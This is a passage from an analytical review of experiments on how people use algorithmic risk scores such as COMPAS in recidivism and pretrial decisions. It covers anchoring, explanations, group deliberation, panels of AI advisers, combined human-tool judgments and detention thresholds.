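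Because everything except the number was the same, this is strong evidence that the score moved people's ratings. It also shows that participants did not reliably notice when a score was several points off. But it doesn't establish that they were biased, because someone who thought COMPAS was informative had good reason to rate a defendant higher after seeing an 8 than after seeing a 2, and nobody had told participants that the scores were false. No group formed an opinion before seeing the score, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have protected them from the false scores.

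Fogliato and colleagues kept the score the same and varied when people saw it. Those who saw it together with the vignette ended up further from the score than those who answered before seeing it, the opposite of what we would expect if an early number anchors people.

| | Score shown at once | Answered first: before the score | Answered first: after the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the tool's percentage | 16.1 points | 18.8 points | 13.3 points |
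| Yes-or-no predictions that differed from the tool's | 34.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| Accuracy | 57.4% | 56.7% | 57.6% |

The paper reports an absence of anchoring, meaning only that the score didn't have detectably more influence when it came first. Participants who saw the score at once still made predictions 2.7 points closer to it than people who hadn't yet seen it. An experiment on order can't rule out a strong influence in both orders, and here the score had some influence in both. The result therefore doesn't contradict Vaccaro and Waldo's finding that people follow the number on the screen.

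It is still odd that answering first brought people closer to the tool's estimates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who saw the score at once may have wanted to prove they weren't just copying it, while the others had already done their own work and felt free to accept it. Another possible explanation is that people who answered first noticed how often the tool's estimates were close to theirs and came to trust it more, but they did not report significantly more trust. A simpler reason may be that the tool's estimate was hard to overlook, because it was the only new thing on the second screen, which also repeated the participant's own estimate and asked both questions again. Of these participants, 11% averaged the two numbers every time.

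A pilot study with 50 people gave the same result for percentages. But for yes-or-no predictions, people in the pilot agreed with the tool slightly more often when they saw its score right away.

Professionals in another field behaved more as the theory of anchoring predicts. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with the help of a tool that flagged likely findings. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who gave a provisional diagnosis first. The second group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the flags. With so few radiologists, the gap is uncertain (p = 0.07). It runs in the opposite direction from the Pennsylvania result, which could be because the radiologists were experts, received yes-or-no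 advice and could leave their earlier answers unchanged, whereas the Pennsylvania participants had to answer again.

The evidence is mixed on whether answering first leads to better use of a score. Green and Chen found slightly better predictions when participants answered first, while the Pennsylvania participants did equally well in both orders. Guo and colleagues dispute the Pennsylvania result. They divide the loss from imperfect reliance into two parts: following the tool too often or too rarely, and following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. In their reanalysis, participants who answered first came closer to the right amount of reliance but lost slightly more from following the tool in the wrong cases.

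That fits the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which people chose poorly when to switch their answers. But the comparison between the two orders is weak, because the method measures reliance against a person's own first answer, and people who saw the score at once never gave one. The ideal decision-maker in the main calculation also nearly has hindsight, because almost every case in the data is unique. Guo and colleagues report that a coarser calculation, meant to avoid this, supports the same conclusions. Other papers have since reused the answer-first data. One of them, *Beyond AI advice* (2026), combines people's predictions with the tool's.

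### Ten seconds per case

Half of the answers in the Pennsylvania experiment took ten seconds or less, including the time to read the vignette, move the slider and choose yes or no. The average was 15 seconds. The median was 12 seconds without revised answers, which were quicker because the participant had just read the case.

Most experiments report only the length of the whole session, which is a poor measure of time per case. In one experiment, Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 47 minutes per participant, but sessions actually averaged 28 minutes. Participants spent only 11 to 15 of those minutes on the 40 cases, depending on whether they had to answer twice. They also divided that time unevenly. Among those who saw the score at once, the average participant spent 12% of it on a single case, probably because of a break.

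Spending more time didn't clearly improve predictions. Participants who spent longer on the survey were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.3), but mainly because a few people had rushed through and done very badly. Correct predictions took no longer on average than wrong ones. Fogliato and colleagues also repeated the comparison between the two orders after excluding answers that took less than three, five or ten seconds, and again found no anchoring. This supports that result, but a judgement made in ten seconds is still unlike a decision at a bail hearing.

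The attention checks removed about 900 workers, leaving the more careful ones. Some people could still have passed by luck, because each check had only two possible answers and nearly everyone faced three, so a guesser had a one-in-eight chance of passing them all. If everyone who failed had been guessing, about 130 other guessers would have passed and made up roughly a quarter of the final sample. That estimate is probably too high, because an attentive person can miss a sentence once. But inattentive answers would help explain why people so often gave a percentage that was inconsistent with their prediction.

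Pay and attention checks seem to affect how long people spend on each case. The pilot had no attention checks and paid everyone a flat $10. Its participants spent an average of 9.7 seconds on a case when they could see the score, compared with 16.1 seconds in the main experiment. The researchers changed both pay and checks at once, so either could explain the difference, and the checks may have raised the average only by removing the fastest participants.

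Because of a programming error, 188 participants saw all 16 or 17 cases where the tool's yes-or-no prediction was right before any where it was wrong. At the end, 80.3% of them said they trusted the tool, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a similar mix of right and wrong predictions in random order. The two groups' estimates were also about equally close to the tool's. Participants received no feedback in this part, so they had no way of knowing that the early predictions were right. The error affected both order groups about equally, so it is unlikely to have caused the surprising result on anchoring.

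### Predictions compared with judges' sentences

The Pennsylvania records also show which offenders the judges sent to prison or jail. The state's sentencing guidelines rest mainly on two scores, one for the gravity of the current offence and one for prior record. Fogliato and colleagues estimated how strongly each score was related to the judges' decisions, the tool's predictions and the participants' predictions. The table gives their results, converted into changes in odds.

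| One step higher on | Odds that the judge imposed incarceration | Odds that the tool predicted rearrest | Odds that a participant predicted rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior record | +46% | +52% | +43% |
| Offence gravity | +63% | +8% | +5% |

Prior record mattered about equally in all three. Offence gravity mattered a great deal in judges' decisions and hardly at all in the predictions. In drug cases, for example, judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, although the two groups had similar rates of new arrest, at 47% and 45%. Participants predicted a rearrest for 66% of the felony group and 59% of the misdemeanour group.

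The experimenters asked only about rearrest and paid for correct predictions, so giving weight to the seriousness of a crime would have cost participants money. Their answers therefore don't show that laypeople care less than judges about seriousness. Fogliato and colleagues expect that judges who took the same survey would make broadly similar predictions. When sentencing someone, a judge also has to consider what the person deserves and what the victim is owed, and may impose the same sentence after lowering the estimated risk from 50% to 40%. The score can also affect a sentence by helping determine when a judge receives a fuller report on the offender, as it does under the system that Pennsylvania had newly adopted when the paper appeared.

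## Whether explaining the score helps

In most of these experiments, participants saw only a percentage or a yes or no, with no explanation of where it came from. Judges who see a COMPAS score are in much the same position. Several teams have tried showing people the tool's reasons for a recidivism prediction, so that they could accept the score when the reasons seemed good and overrule it when they didn't, but the reasons mostly made little difference.

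An explanation could make people more accurate, more likely to agree with the tool, or better at rejecting its mistakes. One of these can happen without the others. Suppose an explanation persuades people to accept five more correct predictions in every 100 cases, and also five more wrong ones. Agreement rises by ten percentage points and accuracy stays the same, but people reject fewer of the tool's mistakes.

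### Kinds of explanation

Take an invented defendant, a 22-year-old man with five prior convictions who faces a burglary charge. The tool predicts a new arrest.

| Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| General weights | "Across all defendants, prior convictions matter most to the prediction, followed by age." |
| Contributions in this case | "His five convictions raised his risk, and his clean juvenile record lowered it." |
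| If-then rule | "For anyone under 25 with more than three convictions, the tool predicts a new arrest." |
| Similar past cases | "Four of the five past defendants most like him had a new arrest." |
| Counterfactual (what would have to differ) | "With one conviction instead of five, the prediction would be no new arrest." |
| Fairness statement | "The tool's predictions of a new arrest are right less often for Black defendants than for white defendants." |

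The fairness statement differs from the rest because it describes the tool's general record and contains nothing about this man.

### Adding a rule to the prediction

To measure what an explanation adds, an experiment has to show the same prediction with and without one. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) did this with 300 Mechanical Turk workers in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*. Half judged whether Broward County defendants would reoffend, and the other half judged whether people in census records had a high income. On each task, 50 participants saw no prediction, 50 saw a yes-or-no prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an if-then rule explaining it. Everyone judged ten practice cases and then 50 more, and learned the right answer after each one.

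On the Broward cases, participants without the tool were right 63.7% of the time, compared with about 69% for the tool. Neither showing the prediction alone nor showing it with a rule significantly changed participants' accuracy (every p-value was above 0.75). With groups this small, a change had to be at least about four points to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the rules.

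The rules did not raise agreement with the tool either. Participants followed its correct predictions more often than its wrong ones, but seeing a rule did not widen that gap. Some of the gap would appear even if participants could not spot the tool's errors, because anyone who is right more than half the time alone will tend to match correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Ten of the 50 people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the tool on their own set of cases, compared with three of the 50 who also saw a rule. That difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the rules helped people outperform the tool.

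Participants who saw rules were more likely to say they used the tool, but they did not agree with it more often. Across both tasks, 34 of the 100 people who saw rules mentioned using it when they described their strategy, compared with 21 of the 100 who saw only predictions.

In the census task, participants who saw the prediction with rules explaining it were significantly more accurate than those with no tool. But the prediction alone also improved accuracy, and adding the rules brought no significant further gain (p = 0.28). Without a prediction-only group, the improvement would have seemed to come from the explanations.

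### Listing the factors or changing them

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) compared four types of explanation with a score shown alone. Its 559 participants each rated the risk of 30 Broward defendants from 0 to 10. Some saw a list of the facts that had raised or lowered the tool's score, either all of them or only the strongest in each direction. Others saw three counterfactuals, altered versions of the defendant that would have reversed the tool's prediction. The altered facts could be any of the six the tool used, or only age, prior convictions and the level of the charge.

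The grades, like Green and Chen's rewards, are 1 minus the Brier score. The figure for participants who were not shown a risk score was calculated for this report from the other figures.

| What participants saw | Average grade | Share of the gap to the tool closed |
|---|---|---|
| No score | About 0.71 | 0% |
| Score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score and all factors | 0.76 | 54% |
| Score and strongest factors | 0.75 | 47% |
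| Score and counterfactuals, any fact | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and counterfactuals, three facts | 0.74 | 38% |
| *Tool alone* | 0.80 | 100% |

No explanation significantly improved on the bare score. Green and Chen had found the same when they showed people the main factors. With each of the four explanations, people did slightly worse than with the bare score, and about as well as if they had answered 5 for every defendant (0.75).

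When the tool had wrongly given a high or low score, participants who saw the counterfactuals that could vary any fact did significantly better than participants who saw only the score (p < 0.05). No other explanation had this effect, and it is the only sign in these experiments that an explanation helped people resist a tool's mistakes about defendants. But people who follow a tool less in every case will also do better in the cases where it is wrong. If the tool gives an 8 to someone who has no new arrest, a participant who lowers the answer to 6 does better, but the same change hurts their grade if the person does have a new arrest. This group's lower overall grade fits that pattern, though the narrower counterfactuals lowered the grade further without bringing the same advantage, so following the tool less may not fully explain the result. With four explanations tested, one result at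 this significance level could also be due to chance.

Participants had more complaints about the counterfactuals than about the lists of factors. Some ignored them because the altered defendants had extremely long records or were decades older. One objected that they showed how the algorithm could have produced a different result, but not why it produced the one it did. Another saw a counterfactual in which more juvenile charges lowered a defendant's score, and concluded that the tool was wrong.

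In every group that saw a score, participants adjusted it more leniently for Black defendants than for white defendants, the opposite of the pattern in Green and Chen's experiments. The difference was 0.15 points on the ten-point scale when participants saw only the score, and 0.59 points when they also saw counterfactuals that could vary any fact. One participant wrote that they assumed the algorithm contained some racism and lowered its scores for Black defendants. But none of the explanations significantly narrowed the racial gap in participants' own false positive rates.

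### Letting people experiment with the tool

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, built an interactive explanation that let participants change a defendant's details, for example by moving a slider for age or prior arrests, and see whether the prediction changed. A simpler, static version coloured each fact according to whether it pointed toward a new offence.

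The researchers ran three tasks. One used the Broward file, and another used the federal pretrial file from Green and Chen's experiments. In the third, people read a short online biography and picked the person's profession from five options. Each task had 1,296 participants in six conditions, which differed in the help people received with the training examples and the 20 test cases.

On both recidivism tasks, no condition was significantly more accurate than any other, including the one in which people worked entirely alone. Participants who saw predictions during the test generally agreed with more of the tool's wrong answers than those who saw none, and the interactive version did not reduce this. It is unclear how much of the extra agreement came from the explanations, because every prediction was shown with one.

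People liked the interactive version, though. More of them called the tool's help useful than with the static version, on both recidivism tasks.

Experimenting with the details may also have drawn people's attention to the wrong ones. When asked afterwards which facts had influenced them most, people who had used the interactive version of the federal task named age and type of offence more often than other participants did, and prior convictions less often. On the Broward task, people who had used the interactive version named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that this reinforces existing biases. People may also have learned how the tool worked, since race was one of its inputs and among the three facts most closely related to new arrests in the Broward data.

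The same experiment tested whether people notice when a tool is used on defendants unlike those in the data it was built from, which happens often. Liu and colleagues fitted their tools only to data on older defendants, then tested them on older and younger ones. Half the test cases in each group had a new offence or violation, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| | Participants alone | Tool |
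|---|---|---|
| Federal file, 25 and over | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Federal file, under 25 | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Broward, 26 and over | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| Broward, under 26 | 54.5% | 56.1% |

The tools lost most of their advantage with younger defendants. The drop was so large partly because the researchers looked for the age split, and then the random sample, that made it largest. Participants who had the tool's help were less accurate than the tool on older defendants. On younger defendants, they were about as accurate as the tool and never significantly more accurate.

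Liu and colleagues suggest that people were better at detecting the tool's mistakes about younger defendants, because they agreed with fewer of its wrong predictions. In the federal file, however, participants who had never seen a prediction also agreed with fewer of them, and they can't have been detecting mistakes. A simpler reading is that the tool made different mistakes about young people than laypeople do.

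### Telling people that the tool may be biased

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried a different kind of explanation, meant to help people make their own decisions more fairly. Their chart showed how racially biased the tool was and how much each fact contributed to the bias.

The 48 participants, equally divided among Black and white men and women, decided whether to grant parole to people with criminal histories from the Broward file. Each participant worked alone, with a recommendation to grant or deny parole, and with both the recommendation and the chart, in varying order. The researchers attached each criminal history to candidates of both races and both sexes, so that the groups had the same records and the same rate of reoffending. They also simulated the advice, making the recommendations right exactly half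 the time and generating the charts from random numbers, so participants could learn nothing useful from either.

Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it, but the difference was not significant. The paper's main claim is that the chart made people fairer, based on the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates. The researchers ignored the direction of the gap so that participants with opposite biases would not cancel each other out.

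A measure like this is above zero even for someone with no bias. A person who judges four Black and four white candidates, and gets three of the first group right and two of the second, has a gap of 25 points because of a single answer. Gaps that arise by chance get smaller with more decisions, and the number of decisions differed across the three conditions. The last column of the table was calculated for this report, for a person who has a 60% chance of being right about each candidate, regardless of race.

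| Condition | Decisions per participant | Average gap by race, as reported | Average gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Unbiased participants would have produced nearly the same decline. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation run before the experiment that the unequal numbers did not significantly affect the results, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to believe the chart made anyone fairer. An equal number of decisions in each condition would have allowed a real test.

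The paper also reports that the chart made decisions to deny parole more accurate. The share of denials that were correct averaged 45% when people worked alone, 53% with recommendations and 63% with the chart. The number of decisions is a likely cause here too. Half the candidates reoffended, so a participant whose denials are mostly wrong must be less than 50% accurate overall. An average of 45% is compatible with 60% overall accuracy only if people who denied parole very rarely pulled the average down. Someone who denies parole to one candidate out of eight and is wrong scores 0%, and such scores are much less common over 32 decisions.

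One finding does not depend on these measures. Participants rated the system significantly harder to use with the chart than without it.

### Why explanations do so little here

The usual account is that an explanation helps only if the reader can use it to check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), titled after this idea, states in its subtitle that explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", in which a person with a tool does better than either would alone. A reader can find the mistake in a worked equation by checking each line, but the reasons for a recidivism prediction show why the tool predicted a new arrest without settling whether there will be one.

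If 100 defendants match the invented burglar in every fact the tool uses, and 60 of them are arrested again, the tool still predicts an arrest for all 100 and gives the same reasons each time. Those reasons describe the tool equally well in the 60 cases where it is right and the 40 where it is wrong, so even a careful reader can't use them to tell the two groups apart.

People still try to check the explanations. Before their main experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 15 students to think aloud while using them. One rejected a prediction because a drug offence seemed too minor to count against the defendant. Another could not see why a violent charge made a violation less likely, though the researchers suggest that people facing serious charges may have more reason to behave. The students were testing the explanations against their intuitions about crime, which will sometimes be wrong where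 a tool fitted to thousands of cases is right.

The same students felt more confident about professions, where the text contains evidence a reader can recognise, such as "PhD" or "surgery". In the main experiment, participants on that task accepted correct predictions close to 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and those who saw predictions during the test were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. That fits the account, but the tool classified about 84% of typical biographies correctly, compared with about 64% for people alone, so following it blindly would also have made participants more accurate.

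Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, used two tasks to vary how much participants knew about the subject. They showed 782 people predictions about recidivism and 561 people predictions about whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot, 83% of participants reported knowing more about one of the tasks, presumably the one about defendants. Each participant judged 32 cases, answering before and after seeing the prediction. The prediction came with no explanation, the general weight of each factor, each factor's contribution in that case, similar past cases or counterfactuals. The researchers wanted explanations to help people understand the tool, recognise when it was uncertain, and calibrate their trust by following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong.

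An extended version of the work, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports that many explanations achieved none of these aims on the task people knew little about. On the more familiar task, showing the contributions in each case achieved more of them, even when the model was complex. Knowledge of the task therefore seems to matter. If recidivism was the familiar task, the result also counts against the idea that explanations are useless for it. The result and that idea may still be compatible, since familiarity was self-reported and an explanation can improve someone's understanding of a tool without showing which of its predictions are wrong.

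Other evidence fits the account less well. Most adults know something about who earns a high income, yet the rules in the census task added no significant benefit over the prediction alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive texts and found that all three explanations it examined reliably improved people's decisions, even though laypeople have almost no ability to check the tool on that task. Liu and colleagues put unaided accuracy in earlier deception experiments at about 51%, compared with 87% for the tool. When the gap is that large, an explanation can help by persuading people to follow the tool more, whether or not they can judge its reasons. On the Broward cases the tool's advantage is only five or six points, so following it more would help much less.

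An explanation could be more useful to someone who knows something that the tool doesn't. If a list of factors shows that unemployment raised a man's score, and his lawyer has told the judge that he started a job last week, the judge has a specific reason to lower the estimate. Participants in these experiments, like those in Green and Chen's, knew almost nothing that the tool didn't.

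## Group decisions, several advisers and combined judgments

In the experiments described so far, participants judged defendants alone, with at most one tool to help them. Another opinion can help only if it is sometimes right where the first was wrong. In the 2018 experiment, the majority judgment of twenty laypeople was little more accurate than one person's, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Researchers have since let people discuss the score, given them several AI advisers, and combined judgments that people and a tool made separately.

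### Groups that discuss the score

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, had 326 Mechanical Turk workers judge Broward County defendants either alone or in groups. Everyone saw eight facts about each defendant, including race, along with whether COMPAS predicted a new offence (a score of 5 or more counted as "yes"). Groups talked in a chatroom until they agreed.

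Groups were not significantly more accurate than individuals and did not understand the tool any better. They followed it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. These findings are consistent because accepting more wrong predictions offsets much of the gain from accepting more correct ones, and the small remaining difference could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

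In the chat logs, some people started from the tool's prediction and some groups used it to settle an argument, which may explain the extra reliance. Groups whose members had different thinking styles relied on the tool less than groups of similar thinkers, but were no more accurate or fair.

Groups were also more confident than individuals when they overruled a wrong prediction. This would help a court only if groups were less confident when they overruled a correct one.

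Groups were also fairer by one standard, because their accuracy was more equal across races. But accuracy can be equal across races while the types of error differ, as in the 2018 experiment, where participants wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### A language model that argues back

The same team then looked for a way to stop groups from following a tool too readily. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) deliberately made a tool less accurate for Black defendants with few prior crimes by leaving them out of its training data. The tool was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% for those defendants.

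Each participant first made a prediction alone. The group then saw the tool's prediction and discussed the case. The majority of members' final answers became the group's decision. In some groups, GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model, played devil's advocate, arguing against a view to test it.

| The language model argued against | Questions at the start only | Took part throughout |
|---|---|---|
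| The tool's prediction | Groups rejected slightly fewer correct predictions (marginal) | Groups relied on the tool more appropriately (significant) |
| The group's majority | No significant effect | No significant effect |

"More appropriately" means accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. The groups improved mainly on defendants like those in the training data, although they most needed help with the others. One likely reason is that a devil's advocate that opposes every prediction gives no hint about which ones are wrong. It can only make people look at the case again, and a short vignette may not contain anything that shows the prediction is wrong. With four versions and several measures, a single significant result is also weak evidence.

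Participants generally rated the versions that took part throughout as more collaborative and of higher quality than those that only asked questions at the start. But people who worked with the version that argued against the tool throughout rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, even though they made the most accurate decisions.

### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people more than one AI adviser. They recruited 348 people through Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing platform, for three tasks: predicting recidivism, income, and whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again.

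In the first of two studies, 84 people each judged 50 Broward County defendants. After answering, they read advice from one, three or five AI advisers in turn and could change their answer. Each adviser was a decision tree, a model that reaches a prediction through a chain of questions about the defendant. The researchers chose trees that were each right about exactly 35 of the 50 defendants, and used a language model to put each tree's reasons into words.

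The number of advisers had no significant effect on accuracy in the recidivism task (p = 0.104), but with fewer than 30 people per group, a modest effect could have gone undetected. In the other two tasks, three advisers improved accuracy compared with one, but five did not. The level of agreement among advisers made a much clearer difference.

| Panel | How often people switched to the majority's answer when their first guess differed |
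|---|---|
| One adviser | 33% |
| Three advisers, unanimous | 56% |
| Three advisers, split 2–1 | 28% |
| Five advisers, unanimous | 67% |
| Five advisers, split 4–1 | 38% |
| Five advisers, split 3–2 | 21% |

A single dissenter nearly halved the rate of switching. Participants became more confident after unanimous advice, and less confident when a panel of three split or a panel of five split 3–2.

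Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the pattern partly to pressure to conform. Some participants described such pressure, and one wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". But on a scale from 0 to 6, participants in the recidivism task rated the pressure at 1.36 with one adviser, 1.10 with three and 1.15 with five. People who felt more pressure from five advisers switched more often (a correlation of 0.42), but this was the only significant correlation of the nine tested across the three tasks. In the second study, giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone barely changed the switching rate in the recidivism task (41% compared with 40%).

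Following a unanimous panel more often can also be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right in 34% of cases and all three are wrong in 3%, so a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time.

However, these advisers' mistakes were related because all the trees came from the same 500 past cases. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all three advisers would have agreed in 37% of cases. The rates at which participants' final answers matched the panel imply that the advisers actually agreed in around 60%. If so, a unanimous panel was probably right only about 80% of the time, and someone who treated three matching opinions as independent evidence would have trusted them too much.

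### Why blending the crowd with COMPAS gains so little

Researchers can also combine judgments without showing anyone advice. Tan and colleagues tried this with Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants. The crowd's score for each defendant was the share of the twenty participants who predicted a new crime. The table shows how often the crowd and COMPAS were right about the same people. A 10–10 tie counts as a prediction of a new crime.

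| | Crowd right | Crowd wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS right | 49.0% | 16.2% |
| COMPAS wrong | 15.9% | 18.9% |

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would judge about 81% of these defendants correctly, missing only the 18.9% that both got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 12%. COMPAS alone is correct for 65%, so there seems to be a lot to gain from choosing well between them.

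When the crowd and COMPAS disagreed, each was right about half the time, so always siding with one of them would not improve accuracy. Combining them can improve accuracy only if information about the defendant helps identify which one is right.

Tan and colleagues combined the crowd's and COMPAS's scores using simple and weighted averages, models that predicted the outcome from both scores and the defendant's details, and models that learned which score to choose. The best combinations had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the crowd and 0.71 for COMPAS, but the improvement was within the margin of error. Always choosing the more accurate score for each defendant would have given an AUC of 0.85. Among the defendants on whom the crowd and COMPAS disagreed, the best combination had an AUC of 0.60, but a model using the crowd's score and the defendant's details, without COMPAS, did almost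 as well (0.59).

When the crowd and COMPAS disagreed, COMPAS tended to give higher ratings to people with no prior crimes, and the crowd tended to give higher ratings to people over 32 with two to five prior crimes. But within each of these groups, the people who were arrested again looked much like those who were not. The crowd and COMPAS weighted age and criminal record differently, and nothing else in the file showed whose weighting was better for a particular person.

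Tan and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise with judges, who have information that isn't in the file. They also warn that this information sometimes misleads judges.

### Two people and a tool, judging separately

*Beyond AI advice* tests a simpler way to combine judgments, which needs no past data on who tends to be right. Take an invented offender from Pennsylvania:

1. One person reads the vignette without seeing a score and predicts a new arrest.
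2. The tool puts the chance of a new arrest at 35%, which counts as a "no".
3. Because they disagree, a second person reads the vignette, also without a score, and says "no". The final answer is "no".

If the first person had said "no", the case would have ended at the second step. Under this rule, called a *hybrid confirmation tree*, at least one person always agrees with the final answer.

To test the rule on rearrest, the researchers reused the yes-or-no answers that participants in the Pennsylvania experiment had given before seeing the score. They applied the rule to every possible pair of people who had judged the same offender, which left 1,983 offenders and 271 participants. The rule required an average of 1.38 people per case, because the first person disagreed with the tool 38% of the time and a second person was then needed.

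It was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than people who had seen the tool's advice (95% interval 4.6 to 7.1). The table also shows the original study's figures, which cover a slightly larger set of cases.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 56.7% |
| One person who answered, saw the score and could revise | 57.6% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | About 63% (57.6% plus the 5.8 points) |
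| Tool alone | 67% |

The rule was clearly more accurate than giving people advice, but always following the tool would have been more accurate still. The rule overturns the tool's prediction only when two people in a row disagree with it. If each person is right 56.7% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, two people who agree are right 63% of the time. That is less than the tool's 67%, so letting them overrule it lowers accuracy on average.

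Most of the gain over advice therefore seems to come from giving the tool more weight. Across the paper's ten datasets, which also cover medical diagnosis and misinformation, people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the tool in 71% of such cases. The second person rejected only 47% of the tool's mistakes, while people who received wrong advice that contradicted their first answer rejected it 80% of the time.

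The rule's accuracy therefore depends on the tool's. On average across the datasets, the rule was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the tool was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the rule would do worse than advice wherever the tool is right less than about 53% of the time. The tool that Chiang and colleagues built with a blind spot is right less often than that for Black defendants with few prior crimes.

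The benefit also depended on how accurate the first person to judge was. In the Pennsylvania data, the rule improved on advice by 11.5 points when that person was among the least accurate third of participants, but by only 0.4 points, which could be chance, when that person was among the most accurate third.

Shared mistakes limited the gain here too. If the people's and the tool's mistakes had all been unrelated, the first person and the tool would have disagreed in about 48% of cases instead of 38%, and the rule's accuracy would have been 65% by the paper's formula, instead of an estimated 63%. That two-point difference is roughly what one would expect when judges who read the same record make some of the same errors.

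*The hybrid confirmation tree*, a companion paper, uses simulations to find when a tool is a better second opinion than another person. The closest all-human equivalent of the rule is a vote in which a third person breaks ties between the first two. If people's decisions are closely correlated with each other but only weakly with the tool's, replacing the second person with the tool can raise accuracy even when the tool is somewhat less accurate than a person. If all these decisions are closely correlated, the rule cannot beat both the tool and the three-person vote, however accurate the people and the tool are.

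## From predicting rearrest to deciding on release

Experimenters can mark a prediction of rearrest right or wrong because records show who was arrested again, but they have no similar record of the right decision about whether to release someone before trial. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) points out that researchers can grade people's decisions only where they can identify a ground truth. For release decisions, the ground truth depends on how bad it is to jail someone needlessly and how bad it is to free someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Neither arrest records nor a more accurate risk score provides that information.

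### One risk, two decisions

Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of a violation (missing court or being arrested again) if released, and two judges accept that figure. Of 100 such defendants, 30 would commit a violation and 70 would not.

Judge A thinks that one needless detention is as bad as one violation. Detaining all 100 would prevent 30 violations at the cost of 70 needless detentions, so A releases the defendant. Judge B thinks a violation is three times as bad. For B, preventing 30 violations is worth 90 needless detentions, which is more than 70, so B detains the same defendant. In general, someone who considers a violation *k* times as bad as a needless detention should detain above this risk:

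cut-off = 1 / (1 + k)

That is 50% for A and 25% for B.

Monahan and Silver (2003) report in *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* that choosing the cut-off is widely agreed to be a matter of policy, not science. They found that nobody had asked policymakers where they would put it, so they surveyed 26 judges about committing people to hospital as a danger to others. Ordinary people disagree widely too. In the pilot studies reported in *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, most subjects would rather spend three days in hospital involuntarily than face an attacker with a knife, but a substantial minority preferred the attack.

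American law limits detention before trial but doesn't specify how high a probability of rearrest justifies it. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law that allows judges to detain people before trial because they are dangerous. The Court held that public safety can outweigh a person's liberty, but it also said that "liberty is the norm" and that such detention is a "carefully limited exception". Under that law, the government must show by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would keep others reasonably safe. The judge also considers the seriousness of the charges and the strength of the evidence.

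In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson argue that, because punishment before trial is banned, courts have to count the full harm to everyone they detain, including people who would have committed a crime. In the example, this means counting 100 detentions instead of 70. Judge B values the prevented violations at only 90, so B should release the defendant as well.

Stevenson and Mayson also asked people to compare jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. On that scale, a month's detention has to prevent at least one aggravated assault to be worthwhile. They cite a validation of COMPAS in which the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of a violent rearrest within a month, so a court would have to jail forty such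 people for a month to prevent one violent offence.

### Separating the estimate from the weight given to it

A risk score can change a judge's estimate of the risk, and it can also change how heavily the judge weighs a given risk against liberty. Advocates of these tools generally assume that only the estimate changes. Green and Chen (2021) tested that assumption with 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

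In the pretrial setting, 1,040 participants judged defendants from a sample of 300, drawn from the same federal file as the researchers' earlier experiments. In the other setting, 1,100 participants judged applicants for government home improvement loans. The tools showed risk as a percentage, in steps of ten, but didn't recommend a decision. The instructions explained what mattered besides risk, such as a defendant's liberty or support for poorer homeowners.

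Green and Chen randomly assigned half the participants in each setting to see the tool's estimate. They also randomly assigned three-quarters to make 30 decisions each (release or detain, approve or reject) and the rest to estimate the risk for 40 people. Nobody did both, because asking decision-makers for a risk estimate would have drawn their attention to risk, and the researchers wanted to measure whether the tool had that effect.

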